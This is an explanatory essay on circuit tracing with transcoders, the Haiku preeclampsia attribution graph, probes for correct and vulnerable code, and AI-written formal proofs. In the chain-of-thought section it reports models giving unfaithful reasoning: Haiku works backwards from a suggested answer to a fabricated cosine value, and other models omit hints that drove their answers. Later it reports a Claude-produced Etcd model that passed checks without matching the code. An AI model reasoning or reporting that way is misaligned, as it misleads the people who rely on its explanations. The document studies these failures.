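A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model, but not how the model computed them. Circuit tracing uses a related network, a transcoder, which receives the same input as an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output. Like a sparse autoencoder, it does this through many rarely active features. Each feature approximates part of the MLP's computation, and researchers can calculate which earlier features activated it.

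Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the activations at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ stands for the activations at layer ℓ, the feature activations a_ℓ and the estimated MLP output ŷ_ℓ are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_1→ℓ a_1 + W_2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

JumpReLU sets every number below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger numbers unchanged. The matrix W_1→ℓ holds what the features of layer 1 contribute to layer ℓ, and so on. Training makes this quantity small, where y_ℓ is the MLP's real output:

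L = Σ_ℓ ||ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ||² + λ Σ_i tanh(c · ||W_i|| · a_i)

The second sum runs over all features, and W_i contains everything feature i writes to any layer. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, strengthening an already strongly active feature adds almost nothing to the penalty. This penalty is therefore closer to a count of active features than the SAE penalty λ||f||₁ is, and it shrinks strong activations less. Since each activation is multiplied by ||W_i||, developers don't need to hold the feature directions at length 1.

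The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active on each token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so its estimates miss roughly a fifth of the variation in the MLPs' outputs. For the research model, a transcoder with 10 million features has an error of 11.5%.

Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives the replacement model. For the research model, the replacement's top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy prompts, keeping only those where the original was correct with less than 80% confidence. The mismatches arise partly because each layer's errors feed into the next.

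### From the replacement model to a graph

The stand-in picks a different token from the original model half the time, so it can't be used uncorrected to explain the original's choice. The researchers therefore correct it for the single prompt under study. They run the original model on that prompt and record, at every layer and token, the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's estimate. They then add each difference back as a constant, which appears in the graph as an error node. Error nodes affect later nodes, but nobody can interpret them or trace what caused them.

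They also hold the attention patterns, which set how much each position takes from each earlier one, and the divisors in the rescaling steps at their values from the original run. The corrected stand-in then reproduces the original's answer exactly. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the stand-in to an approximation of a curve around one point, which is exact at that point but can drift away from the curve elsewhere.

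With attention fixed, the influences on a feature simply add up. An edge from a source s to a target t is the source's activation times the weight of the connection, and the target's total input h_t is the sum of its incoming edges:

A_s→t = a_s × w_s→t

h_t = Σ_s A_s→t

The target's activation is JumpReLU(h_t). The weight w_s→t covers every route from s to t that doesn't pass through another feature, including routes through the fixed attention.

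An invented medical graph has three features and one output, the word "visual". The pregnancy feature has an activation of 2.0, and the high-blood-pressure feature has an activation of 1.5. The preeclampsia feature has a threshold of 1.0.

| Edge | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy → preeclampsia | 2.0 × 0.6 | 1.2 |
| High blood pressure → preeclampsia | 1.5 × 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Error node → preeclampsia | constant | 0.2 |
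| Preeclampsia → "visual" | 2.0 × 0.9 | 1.8 |
| High blood pressure → "visual" | 1.5 × 0.2 | 0.3 |

The preeclampsia feature receives 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.0, which is above its threshold, so its activation is 2.0. The word "visual" then gets a score of 2.1. Multiplying the shares along each route gives each source's contribution to that score. The preeclampsia feature supplies 86% of the score, and 60% of that feature's input comes from pregnancy, so about 51% of the score comes from pregnancy. Blood pressure contributes another 40% through its two routes combined, and the error node contributes 9%.

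Suppose the word "appetite" has a score of 1.0. Switching off the preeclampsia feature lowers "visual" to 0.3, and "appetite" becomes the top answer. Removing pregnancy instead has the same effect, because the preeclampsia feature then receives only 0.8, which is below its threshold, and switches off completely. Judging by the edges alone, "visual" would lose only 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 and stay just ahead at 1.02. The edges describe what contributed on this run, and they can mislead about what would have happened without one of the contributions.

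### Pruning, grouping and intervention

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The researchers rank the nodes by their total influence on the output and keep those that account for about 80% of that influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. A completeness score can measure this loss as the share of the important nodes' input that comes from known sources rather than from errors or deleted nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 scored 0.70 and one with 27 scored 0.58.

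Researchers then combine related features by hand. In another acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters there, so the researchers group them together. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no version that could replace this manual work, though others have since worked on automating the labels. The diagrams in the two papers show groups, so they depend partly on the researchers' judgement. Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, which limited their ability to choose groups that fit the results they hoped for.

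The interventions take place in the original model. Researchers usually set a group of features to a negative multiple of its original activation, because setting it to zero often isn't enough to change the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism, so the intervention has to be stronger to make up for the rest. They chose the strength largely by trial and error, and typically intervened over the range of layers where the effect was largest.

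Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic. Suppose a graph shows that A excites B and B excites C. With attention fixed, suppressing A will almost certainly lower B, because the experiment uses the same weights as the graph. The effects on C and on the model's answer are a real test, so Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important check.

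### The unspoken diagnosis

The medical prompt describes a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. Haiku has to complete a sentence naming the one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answer is "visual disturbances", followed by "proteinuria" (protein in the urine).

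Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder that involves high blood pressure and can damage the liver, kidneys and brain. The prompt doesn't include the disease's name, but it activated features in Haiku that respond most strongly to the word "preeclampsia", and others that respond to the disease's symptoms or to discussions of it. Lindsey and colleagues grouped these features together.

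In the graph, features for the pregnancy, the pain, the headache, the blood pressure and the liver results all feed the preeclampsia group. Pregnancy contributes most, followed by blood pressure, and the others contribute much less. The preeclampsia group feeds features for further signs of the disease, including the two likely answers. The patient's symptoms also activate features for an alternative explanation, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts.

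Inhibiting the preeclampsia features switched off the features for its other symptoms and changed Haiku's most likely answer to "decreased appetite", a common symptom of the rival diagnosis, gallbladder disease. A sensible question about that diagnosis would be surprising if the intervention had merely damaged the model, so the result is good evidence that these features influence the recommendation. A comparison with equally large pushes in random directions would make the evidence stronger.

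The earlier links have less support. The intervention suppressed the diagnosis, not the pregnancy or the blood pressure, so the claim that those two contribute most rests on the graph. The claim is medically plausible, since preeclampsia by definition arises in or just after pregnancy and involves high blood pressure. Researchers could test it further by giving Haiku the same case with a blood pressure of 118/74 and seeing whether its question changes. The pain and liver results are also worth varying, because they are warning signs of severe disease and the graph gives them little weight.

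In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) read the case as evidence that Haiku was not just repeating words that often occur together. If it had been, they argue, the edges should have run from the words of the prompt to "visual disturbances" without passing through a diagnosis. But they think a single trace can justify only local trust, for this type of diagnosis in this type of case, because the connections are specific to such cases.

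A model can reach a recommendation both directly and through a diagnosis, so treating these as alternatives may be too simple. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku reached "Austin" partly through features for Texas and partly through a direct connection from Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues report that Haiku also seems to use many rules of thumb at once in medical prompts, some less clinically sound than others. A safety argument would need to show which of these rules determines the answer when they conflict.

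Haiku may have several circuits that can each produce the same diagnosis. Queloz and Beckmann recount a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, who searched the small model GPT-2 twenty times for a set of connections that could perform a task on its own, each time penalising connections used in sets they had already found. They found several such sets with little overlap. If Haiku is similar, a correct trace of one route to a diagnosis would not show how the model behaves when it uses another.

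### A case the researchers could not settle

Lindsey and colleagues traced three more medical prompts. For a woman with a sudden severe headache at the back of her head, Haiku suggested asking about neck stiffness, and the graph connected the prompt to this suggestion through features for bleeding around the brain. Features for meningitis were also active, although that diagnosis was unlikely. For a student with fever, confusion and a stiff neck, Haiku suggested asking about a rash, and the graph's path went through meningitis features.

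The fourth patient is a 45-year-old man with a month of fatigue and worsening breathlessness, whose ankles swell by evening. Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. The graph contains features for heart failure, which receive input from the swollen ankles and the breathlessness, as expected. It also has features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. These promote "chest pain" but receive only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt, so the graph barely shows what activated them.

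Chest pain is an excellent symptom to ask about here because it helps tell the two conditions apart. The researchers could not determine whether Haiku had compared how likely chest pain is in each condition, or whether it was influenced by how quickly acute coronary syndrome can kill. The graph is consistent with the model weighing two diagnoses, following a rule that dangerous conditions come first, or simply associating heart problems with chest pain.

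These explanations would lead to different advice for other patients. If the model always favours the deadliest condition, it could send many people for unnecessary tests. If it only associates the heart with chest pain, it could miss heart attacks that cause no pain, which happen more often in older people and people with diabetes. The answer was good and the trace was partly readable, but a doctor could not use the trace to predict which of these mistakes to expect.

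### How much the graphs capture

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and even those cover only a small fraction of what the model computed. An experienced person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, but the interventions take additional time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, estimates a few hours of work even for prompts of only tens of words.

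The preeclampsia prompt has 44 words, and the graph explains the start of a two-word answer. A hospital record can run to thousands of words and a treatment plan to hundreds. At the same rates, a hospital that wanted graphs for 100 recommendations a day would need 100 to 200 hours of specialist work daily and would gain insight into about 25 of the recommendations.

Ameisen and colleagues measured the gaps with two scores, completeness and replacement. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the words of the prompt rather than to an error node. An example graph on the research model, for the word "telephone" in a phrase about patent examiners, scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The replacement score is lower because gaps accumulate. If known sources account for 80% of the input at each of two successive steps, only 64% is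 explained from end to end. The scores for Haiku's medical graphs may differ, and Haiku's transcoder has nearly twice the reconstruction error of the research model's.

Even high scores would not show that the model uses the mechanism in the graph. To test this, the researchers switched off features in the research model one at a time, on 20 prompts, and measured how much each later feature changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence the graphs predicted was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graphs had ordered all the effects correctly. Graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which experiments are worth running.

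A broader test gave weaker results. The researchers made the same change in the research model and in its corrected stand-in, then compared the effects. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 (identical directions would give 1), but the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The effects differed more over further layers, especially in size. A medical chain from symptoms to diagnosis to question spans many layers, and the stand-in is least reliable over that distance.

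### How a graph can mislead

Because the method fixes the attention patterns, the graph can't explain why the model attended to some words and not others. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that it says "B" because it attended to option B, but not how it recognised 1945 as correct. Medical knowledge tests often use this format, so a graph of such an answer could leave out the medical knowledge behind it altogether.

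Error nodes sometimes hide the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malicious software, written with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace why the model refused. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text like it. Hospital notes full of local abbreviations and typing errors might cause similar trouble, although nobody seems to have measured this.

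The graphs also show only active features, but an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default but suppressed by familiar names. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model recognised his name and confidently gave one he did not write. To explain the mistake, the researchers had to look specifically for the suppressed features. A model that recognises a drug's name but has learned little about its dosing might fail in the same way, and the standard graph would not show the suppressed features.

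Finally, the transcoder can reach the same result as the model by different means. Its features write to many layers at once, which shortens long chains of features and makes the graphs easier to read, but can also leave out steps. For one analogy about capital cities, a graph built from single-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph did not show this.

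### Replications and coarser maps

Outside researchers can't repeat the preeclampsia experiment because Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, but they have tried the method on smaller open models. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced a joint report on these efforts by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. The groups reproduced many of the original findings and obtained generally sensible graphs for models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Some parts remained uninterpretable, and error nodes often blocked the important paths. The behaviours they could study in small models were also simpler than those in Haiku.

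One disagreement is about how models add numbers. Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 contains features that resemble lookup-table entries, such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers on a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. The joint report suggests that transcoders "shatter" such shapes because training rewards them for preserving information but not geometry. The features could then predict each sum correctly but misrepresent the model's general method.

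The report also describes each graph as an execution trace, a record of one run. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. To derive a diagnostic procedure that a doctor could check, researchers would have to trace many cases related to the preeclampsia one and find what they share.

A closer match to the model's outputs does not guarantee better graphs, either. The groups trained one GPT-2 transcoder further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's. The difference between the predictions, measured by KL divergence, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

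Research on medical knowledge in larger open models has been less detailed. In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) looked for the layers that matter for age, symptoms, diseases and drugs in five models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. They removed layers one at a time, copied activations between prompts, and examined how activations clustered. In Llama 3.3-70B, they placed drug dosage in the first half of the layers but called the result inconclusive. They also found a break between 17 and 18 in how one layer represents age. This could matter for prescribing to teenagers, but locating the break doesn't show whether the model uses it when recommending a dose.

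### What finding no problem would be worth

Lindsey and colleagues considered how their method might contribute to a safety case and expect that it would often miss a dangerous mechanism. They write that a search that found nothing wrong could probably justify only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% probability that a model has a dangerous flaw, and that the search would reveal such a flaw one time in four and never raise a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is

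(0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 7.7%

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true detection rate for medical flaws. If the rate were 95%, a search that found nothing would lower the probability of a flaw to about 0.6%. Developers would have to plant known flaws in models and count how many the method finds to make such a result persuasive.

A positive finding can be much more useful. If a trace showed that a model's question depended on the patient's surname, and an intervention confirmed it, the hospital would have a specific fault to test for and fix, even without a complete explanation of the model.

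### The model's written rationale

Haiku also wrote explanations of its recommendations, which take a minute to read, while tracing takes hours. For the pregnant patient, it wrote that the symptoms strongly suggested preeclampsia and that visual disturbances were a critical warning sign, which fits the trace. For the man with swollen ankles, it listed conditions that chest pain could indicate and wrote that the answer would change the urgency of further tests. The researchers could not confirm this kind of reasoning in the graph.

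In both cases Haiku answered before writing its rationale, so the rationale can't have influenced the answer. The rationale may still describe the reasons correctly, but only a separate test can show whether it does. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, which is called chain of thought, the text can affect the answer but may not include everything that affected it.

Lindsey and colleagues used their method to find a case where Haiku's written reasoning didn't match its internal computation. They asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate directly, by 5, and told it that someone had already worked out the answer to be 4. The graph shows Haiku working backwards from 4 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the value of the cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, its written calculation arrived at those. A suspected diagnosis in a referral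 letter could influence a medical model in the same way.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects many such results. Turpin and colleagues rearranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their explanations never mentioned it. Chen and colleagues inserted a hint that gave away an answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. These rates should not be applied to current medical systems, because the models are old and other researchers have warned that hint experiments can exaggerate the problem. The experiments still show that a detailed rationale can omit a decisive influence.

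Barez and colleagues count a written chain of reasoning as an explanation only if the reasoning is sound, the conclusion depends on its steps, and no critical cause is missing. A hospital could test some of this without access to the model's activations. It could reverse one step of a rationale, for example by changing "blood pressure is severely raised" to "blood pressure is normal", let the model continue from there, and see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, the model was probably not relying on that step.

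Researchers often skip such tests. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, relied on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's actual reasoning. The medical sample is small, but the practice is clearly not rare. Barez and colleagues still want models to write out their reasoning, because it helps people communicate with the models and monitor them.

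*Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026) examines whether a model gives similar reasons for similar patients. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote 750 diagnoses for 50 difficult published cases under three kinds of prompt. A language model then converted each text into a graph of symptoms, diagnoses and the relations between them. Patel, a physician, checked a sample of 30 graphs and found 98.4% of the relations correct.

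Patel then compared graphs from the same model for different patients. Graphs for clinically similar cases had an average similarity of 0.475, and those for dissimilar cases 0.472. Two graphs extracted from the same text scored 0.825, so the measure can detect similarity. Graphs from two models diagnosing the same case were about as similar if both were right (0.488) as if both were wrong (0.484).

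The similarity score is a coarse measure, however, because about 89% of it comes from the general form of the reasoning, which hardly varies between cases. When Patel compared only the medical content, similar cases overlapped more than dissimilar ones, but both overlaps were tiny. Even two extractions from the same text agreed at only 0.43 on content. Patel also did not compare the models with doctors, whose written reasoning on such unusual cases might vary just as much. Given these limits, the result does not prove that the models lack a stable way of diagnosing, but a doctor who finds a model's reasoning convincing for one patient still has little basis for expecting the same reasoning for the next.

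### What medical-device regulators ask

Whether such a system counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must be for health professionals, must not analyse medical images, and must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't rely primarily on them. A chatbot that advises patients directly does not qualify for this exemption.

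An unfaithful rationale is a problem for that last condition, because the doctor may be reviewing reasons the model did not use. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, interprets "basis" more broadly. In its guidance, the agency asks makers to describe the intended patients, the required inputs, the general logic and data behind the software, and the results of its validation. A doctor can also check a recommendation against the patient's record and clinical guidelines.

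Software that falls outside the exemption needs more evidence. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks makers of AI-enabled devices to describe the model and its data, to report performance on independent test data, including for relevant patient groups, and in some cases to plan for monitoring after release. In the European Union, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher under the Medical Device Regulation, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. The maker also has to supply clinical evidence and monitor the product in use.

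None of these rules requires a trace of the model's activations. The maker of a tool for pregnant patients could include the preeclampsia graph as supporting material, but would still have to show how often the tool misses the disease in women who have it.

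## Features for correct code, and checking the code itself

Judging whether Haiku asked the pregnant patient the right question took medical knowledge, but researchers can test code by running it. They can then label hundreds of a model's outputs as right or wrong and look for features that separate the two groups.

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with Gemma-2 2B, one of the models in the legal study. They used MBPP, a public set of about 1,000 short Python exercises. Each prompt contained a task description and three tests, such as one giving the cost a path-finding function should return for a particular grid. Gemma wrote one program per exercise, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all three tests. They used half of the exercises to select features, a tenth to set thresholds and steering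 strengths, and the rest to measure the results. The paper reports the results as percentages, which are consistent with a final set of 388 programs, 116 correct and 272 incorrect.

### Choosing the features

Tahimic and Cheng read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before Gemma had written any code. So their detector predicts whether the model will fail at an exercise, but it can't find a bug in a finished program.

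They discarded features that fired on more than 2% of a sample of general text and searched all 26 layers for the rest. For prediction, they wanted features that fire more strongly before wrong programs than before right ones, or the reverse. They ranked them by a t-statistic:

t = (m_wrong − m_right) / √(s²_wrong/n_wrong + s²_right/n_right)

Here m is the mean of the feature's non-zero activations, s is their standard deviation and n is the number of programs. The best predictor of errors scored 5.7, and the best predictor of correct code, with the two groups swapped, scored 5.1. But the search covered roughly 400,000 features, and if their scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest would be about 4.7 by luck alone. The results on the remaining exercises therefore matter much more than these scores.

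For steering, the researchers wanted features that behave like on/off switches. They scored each feature by taking the share of correct programs for which it fired and subtracting the share of incorrect programs for which it fired. The feature they chose for steering towards correct code scored 0.221, so it fired 22 percentage points more often before correct programs than before incorrect ones.

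### An alarm that flags almost everything

The error detector reached an F1 of 0.821, and the detector for correct code reached 0.504. F1 combines two measures. Precision, P, is the share of flagged programs that really are wrong, and recall, R, is the share of wrong programs that the detector flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The error detector had a precision of 0.703 and a recall of 0.985. The detector of correct code had a precision of 0.362 and a recall of 0.828. These figures imply roughly the following counts.

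| | Wrong programs (272) | Right programs (116) |
|---|---|---|
| Error detector raises the alarm | 268 | 113 |
| Error detector stays silent | 4 | 3 |
| Correctness detector approves | 169 | 96 |
| Correctness detector does not approve | 103 | 20 |

Tahimic and Cheng conclude that Gemma represents wrong code as an anomaly but has no matching representation of correct code. Most of this asymmetry seems to come from how often Gemma fails. About 70% of its programs were wrong, so flagging every program as wrong would give a precision of 0.70, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.824, slightly better than the error detector. Calling every program correct would give an F1 of 0.460, which the correctness detector does beat. Both detectors have an AUC of about 0.6, not far above chance.

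The same problem affects a test of robustness. When the researchers made Gemma's choice of tokens more random, the error detector's F1 rose to 0.986. But very random sampling ruins most code, and if 97% of the programs failed, flagging every program would give the same score.

An alarm can be useful even if it is often wrong, as long as someone has time to check what it flags. The error detector would send 381 of the 388 programs to a reviewer. A certificate must meet a stricter standard, because people will run the programs it approves without checking them again. Nearly two-thirds of the programs that the correctness detector approved were wrong. Approving the programs that the error detector left unflagged would work no better, since four of those seven were wrong. A more accurate detector would face the same difficulty, because a certificate has to rule out every fault, whereas one sign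 of trouble is enough to justify an alarm.

### Steering towards correct code

Adding the steering feature's direction while Gemma wrote code fixed 11 of the wrong programs (4.04%) and broke 17 of the right ones (14.66%), so the number of correct programs fell from 116 to 110. Some of the repairs were real improvements. In one exercise, Gemma had set the count of every letter in a string to zero, and with steering it wrote a loop that counted them.

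Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when the error detector predicts a failure. That would hardly help here, because the detector also flagged 113 of the 116 correct programs.

They also removed the steering direction from the model's weights, which broke 84% of the programs that had been correct, compared with 19% when they removed an unrelated direction. They take this as proof that the direction is necessary for correct code. But the altered model often produced only comments or nothing at all, so the direction may be necessary for writing code at all.

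### Features for vulnerable code

Code can do its job and pass every ordinary test but still let an attacker in. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) took pairs of secure and insecure snippets in several programming languages and subtracted the average activations for one group from those for the other. When a model wrote insecure code, its activations along the resulting direction often indicated the flaw as it was being written, but this did not stop the model from writing it.

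In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) asked whether the model components from which a flaw can be read also cause it. They collected 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs from Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the programs were made vulnerable on purpose, with an instruction such as "skip input validation". They labeled the programs using CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known kinds of flaws.

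Probes on whole layers told safe from vulnerable code with an accuracy of 71% to 87%. Yan and Yao then turned to single attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention part. They switched off each head in turn and measured how far the model's preference for the safe program over the vulnerable one changed. A head's influence had almost nothing to do with how well a probe could read the flaw from it: the rank correlation was never above 0.072 in size. For each of the five kinds of flaw, the most influential head ranked between 65th and 250th by probe accuracy. (They tested only the 256 heads with the best probes, out of 1,024, so even more influential heads may exist.)

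Steering the influential heads reduced vulnerabilities by 14.6 percentage points more than steering the heads with the best probes. It also made the programs less likely to work, so Yan and Yao added a second direction, for functional correctness, at other heads. Steering with both directions reduced the share of vulnerable programs by 26.9 points on average and raised the share of working programs by 7.5.

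For one flaw that lets untrusted data become live program objects, the share of vulnerable code fell from 64.7% to zero. But the test had only 51 exercises, so by the 3/n rule it supports only the claim that the rate is below about 6%, and only for flaws CodeQL can detect.

Attribution graphs can also be used to flag lines of code that are probably wrong. In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed a graph for each line of code that Gemma-2 2B wrote. They reduced each graph to a list of statistics, such as its density and the influence of its error nodes, and trained a classifier on these to predict whether the line was wrong. The classifier outperformed other methods that do not run the code. However, the individual statistics are only modestly predictive. The number of active features, for example, differs between right and wrong lines by about half a standard deviation, which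 on its own would correspond to an AUC of about 0.64. The labels came from another language model, GPT-4o, so the classifier may have learned some of GPT-4o's mistakes. The method also uses the graphs only as statistical signs of error, and nobody has to understand what they show.

### A dose limit in an infusion pump

Infusion pumps deliver drugs into a vein at a controlled rate. Suppose a model writes this invented routine for one:

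```
MAX_DOSE = 20    # micrograms per kg per minute

def pump_rate(dose, weight, conc):    # conc in mg per mL
    if dose > MAX_DOSE:
        raise ValueError("dose too high")
    return dose * weight * 60 / (1000 * conc)    # mL per hour
```

For a patient of 70 kg, a dose of 5 and a drug at 1.6 mg per mL, it returns 13.1 mL per hour. A trace of how the model wrote these lines would have to explain at least the following:

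- How the model interpreted the specification. "Never exceed 20" could mean refusing a higher dose, lowering it to 20 or sounding an alarm, and the model chose to refuse.
- Where the 60 and the 1000 came from. They convert minutes to hours and milligrams to micrograms, and leaving out the 1000 would give the patient a thousand times too much.
- Which unusual inputs the model took into account. A negative dose passes the check. So does "not a number", a special value that software often uses for missing data, because every comparison with it is false.
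- How the model connected distant lines. In a real program, MAX_DOSE might be hundreds of lines away, and another function might change the dose after the check.

Each attribution graph explains one token, and the routine has dozens. Even a complete set of graphs would only explain why the model failed to handle missing values. A reviewer who knows how "not a number" behaves can see the fault in the code without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. The reviewer can then change the check to `if not (0 <= dose <= MAX_DOSE)`, which rejects both negative and missing doses.

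### How a proof replaces trust in the author

Tests and reviews can miss cases. Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) explains how this works in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer states what must be true before a routine runs (the precondition) and what must be true afterwards (the postcondition). Loops also need an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. For the corrected pump routine, a simplified specification might be:

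requires weight > 0 and conc > 0

ensures 0 ≤ rate × conc × 1000 ≤ 20 × weight × 60

The middle term of the postcondition is the number of micrograms the pump delivers per hour, and the right-hand term is the permitted maximum. The proof starts from the check, which ensures that the dose is between 0 and 20. The last line of the routine makes rate × conc × 1000 equal to dose × weight × 60. Since the weight is positive, this product can't be larger than 20 × weight × 60. The proof covers every possible dose, weight and concentration, which no number of test cases could do. If the model had left out the 1000, the proof would fail.

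Dafny turns such claims into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. In systems such as Rocq and Lean, the author writes out the proof and a small program checks each step against fixed rules of logic. The checker neither has nor needs access to the activations of a model that wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. The result is a proof about the code. Proving something about the neural network's behaviour is far harder, and researchers have managed it only for very small models.

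People still have to trust the checker. *Keel* (2026) presents a checker for programs that run inside the Linux kernel and a proof that the checker is sound. Its developers tested Keel and an older checker on about 64 million altered proofs. Keel never crashed, while the older one turned out to have several bugs.

### Proofs written by AI in 2026

Until recently, proofs of this kind took too much work to be practical for most software. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines. Experts spent years proving that it does exactly what its specification requires.

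Language models have greatly reduced the work needed for formal verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

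The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. Each library has small test programs, called harnesses, that feed it these inputs. Claude proved that the harnesses would not fail on any input of less than 64 MB. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) defines a failure as a crash, a memory error or a failed check inside the program. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

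OpenNET's Russian-language article *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that the earlier tests had missed. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression software zlib conforms to its published standard. This is a stronger result than the absence of crashes, because the standard was written independently of the code.

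Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries apply to code for RISC-V, a processor design that is simpler to model than x86, the design used in most servers and many laptops. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering a complete x86 program as it runs on Linux.

AI systems still fail on many proofs in large existing projects. *KVerus* (2026) reports success on 51% of such tasks in the language Rust. Its system also verified 23 functions in a real project that had no proofs before. When a system fails to produce a proof, the developer knows that the proof is missing, whereas the Gemma detector would give a developer no warning about the 169 wrong programs it approved.

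### What the proof leaves out

A routine that always returned zero would satisfy the pump's specification, because zero is never above the limit, but a patient who depends on the drug could die. The specification should also require the pump to deliver the dose the doctor ordered.

Gaps like this are common when language models write the specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used an existing method to have Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny. On one set of exercises, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so verification showed little more than that they were well formed and would finish. The model was following its instructions, since the method's example prompt has no postcondition either. Vempaty and colleagues built a system that always ties the proof to a separate specification,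 but 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

One remedy they describe is to turn the postcondition into a program and feed it wrong answers. If the pump's postcondition accepts a rate of zero for a patient who needs 13.1 mL per hour, someone has to strengthen it.

A proof can also concern the wrong program. Tolmach and Klaus recount how researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database. Claude returned essentially a textbook description of the underlying algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. The pump routine could have a similar problem. Dafny's real numbers are exact and have no "not a number" value. A Dafny proof could therefore succeed even for the original check, if that check also ruled out negative doses, while the Python version on the pump let missing values through.

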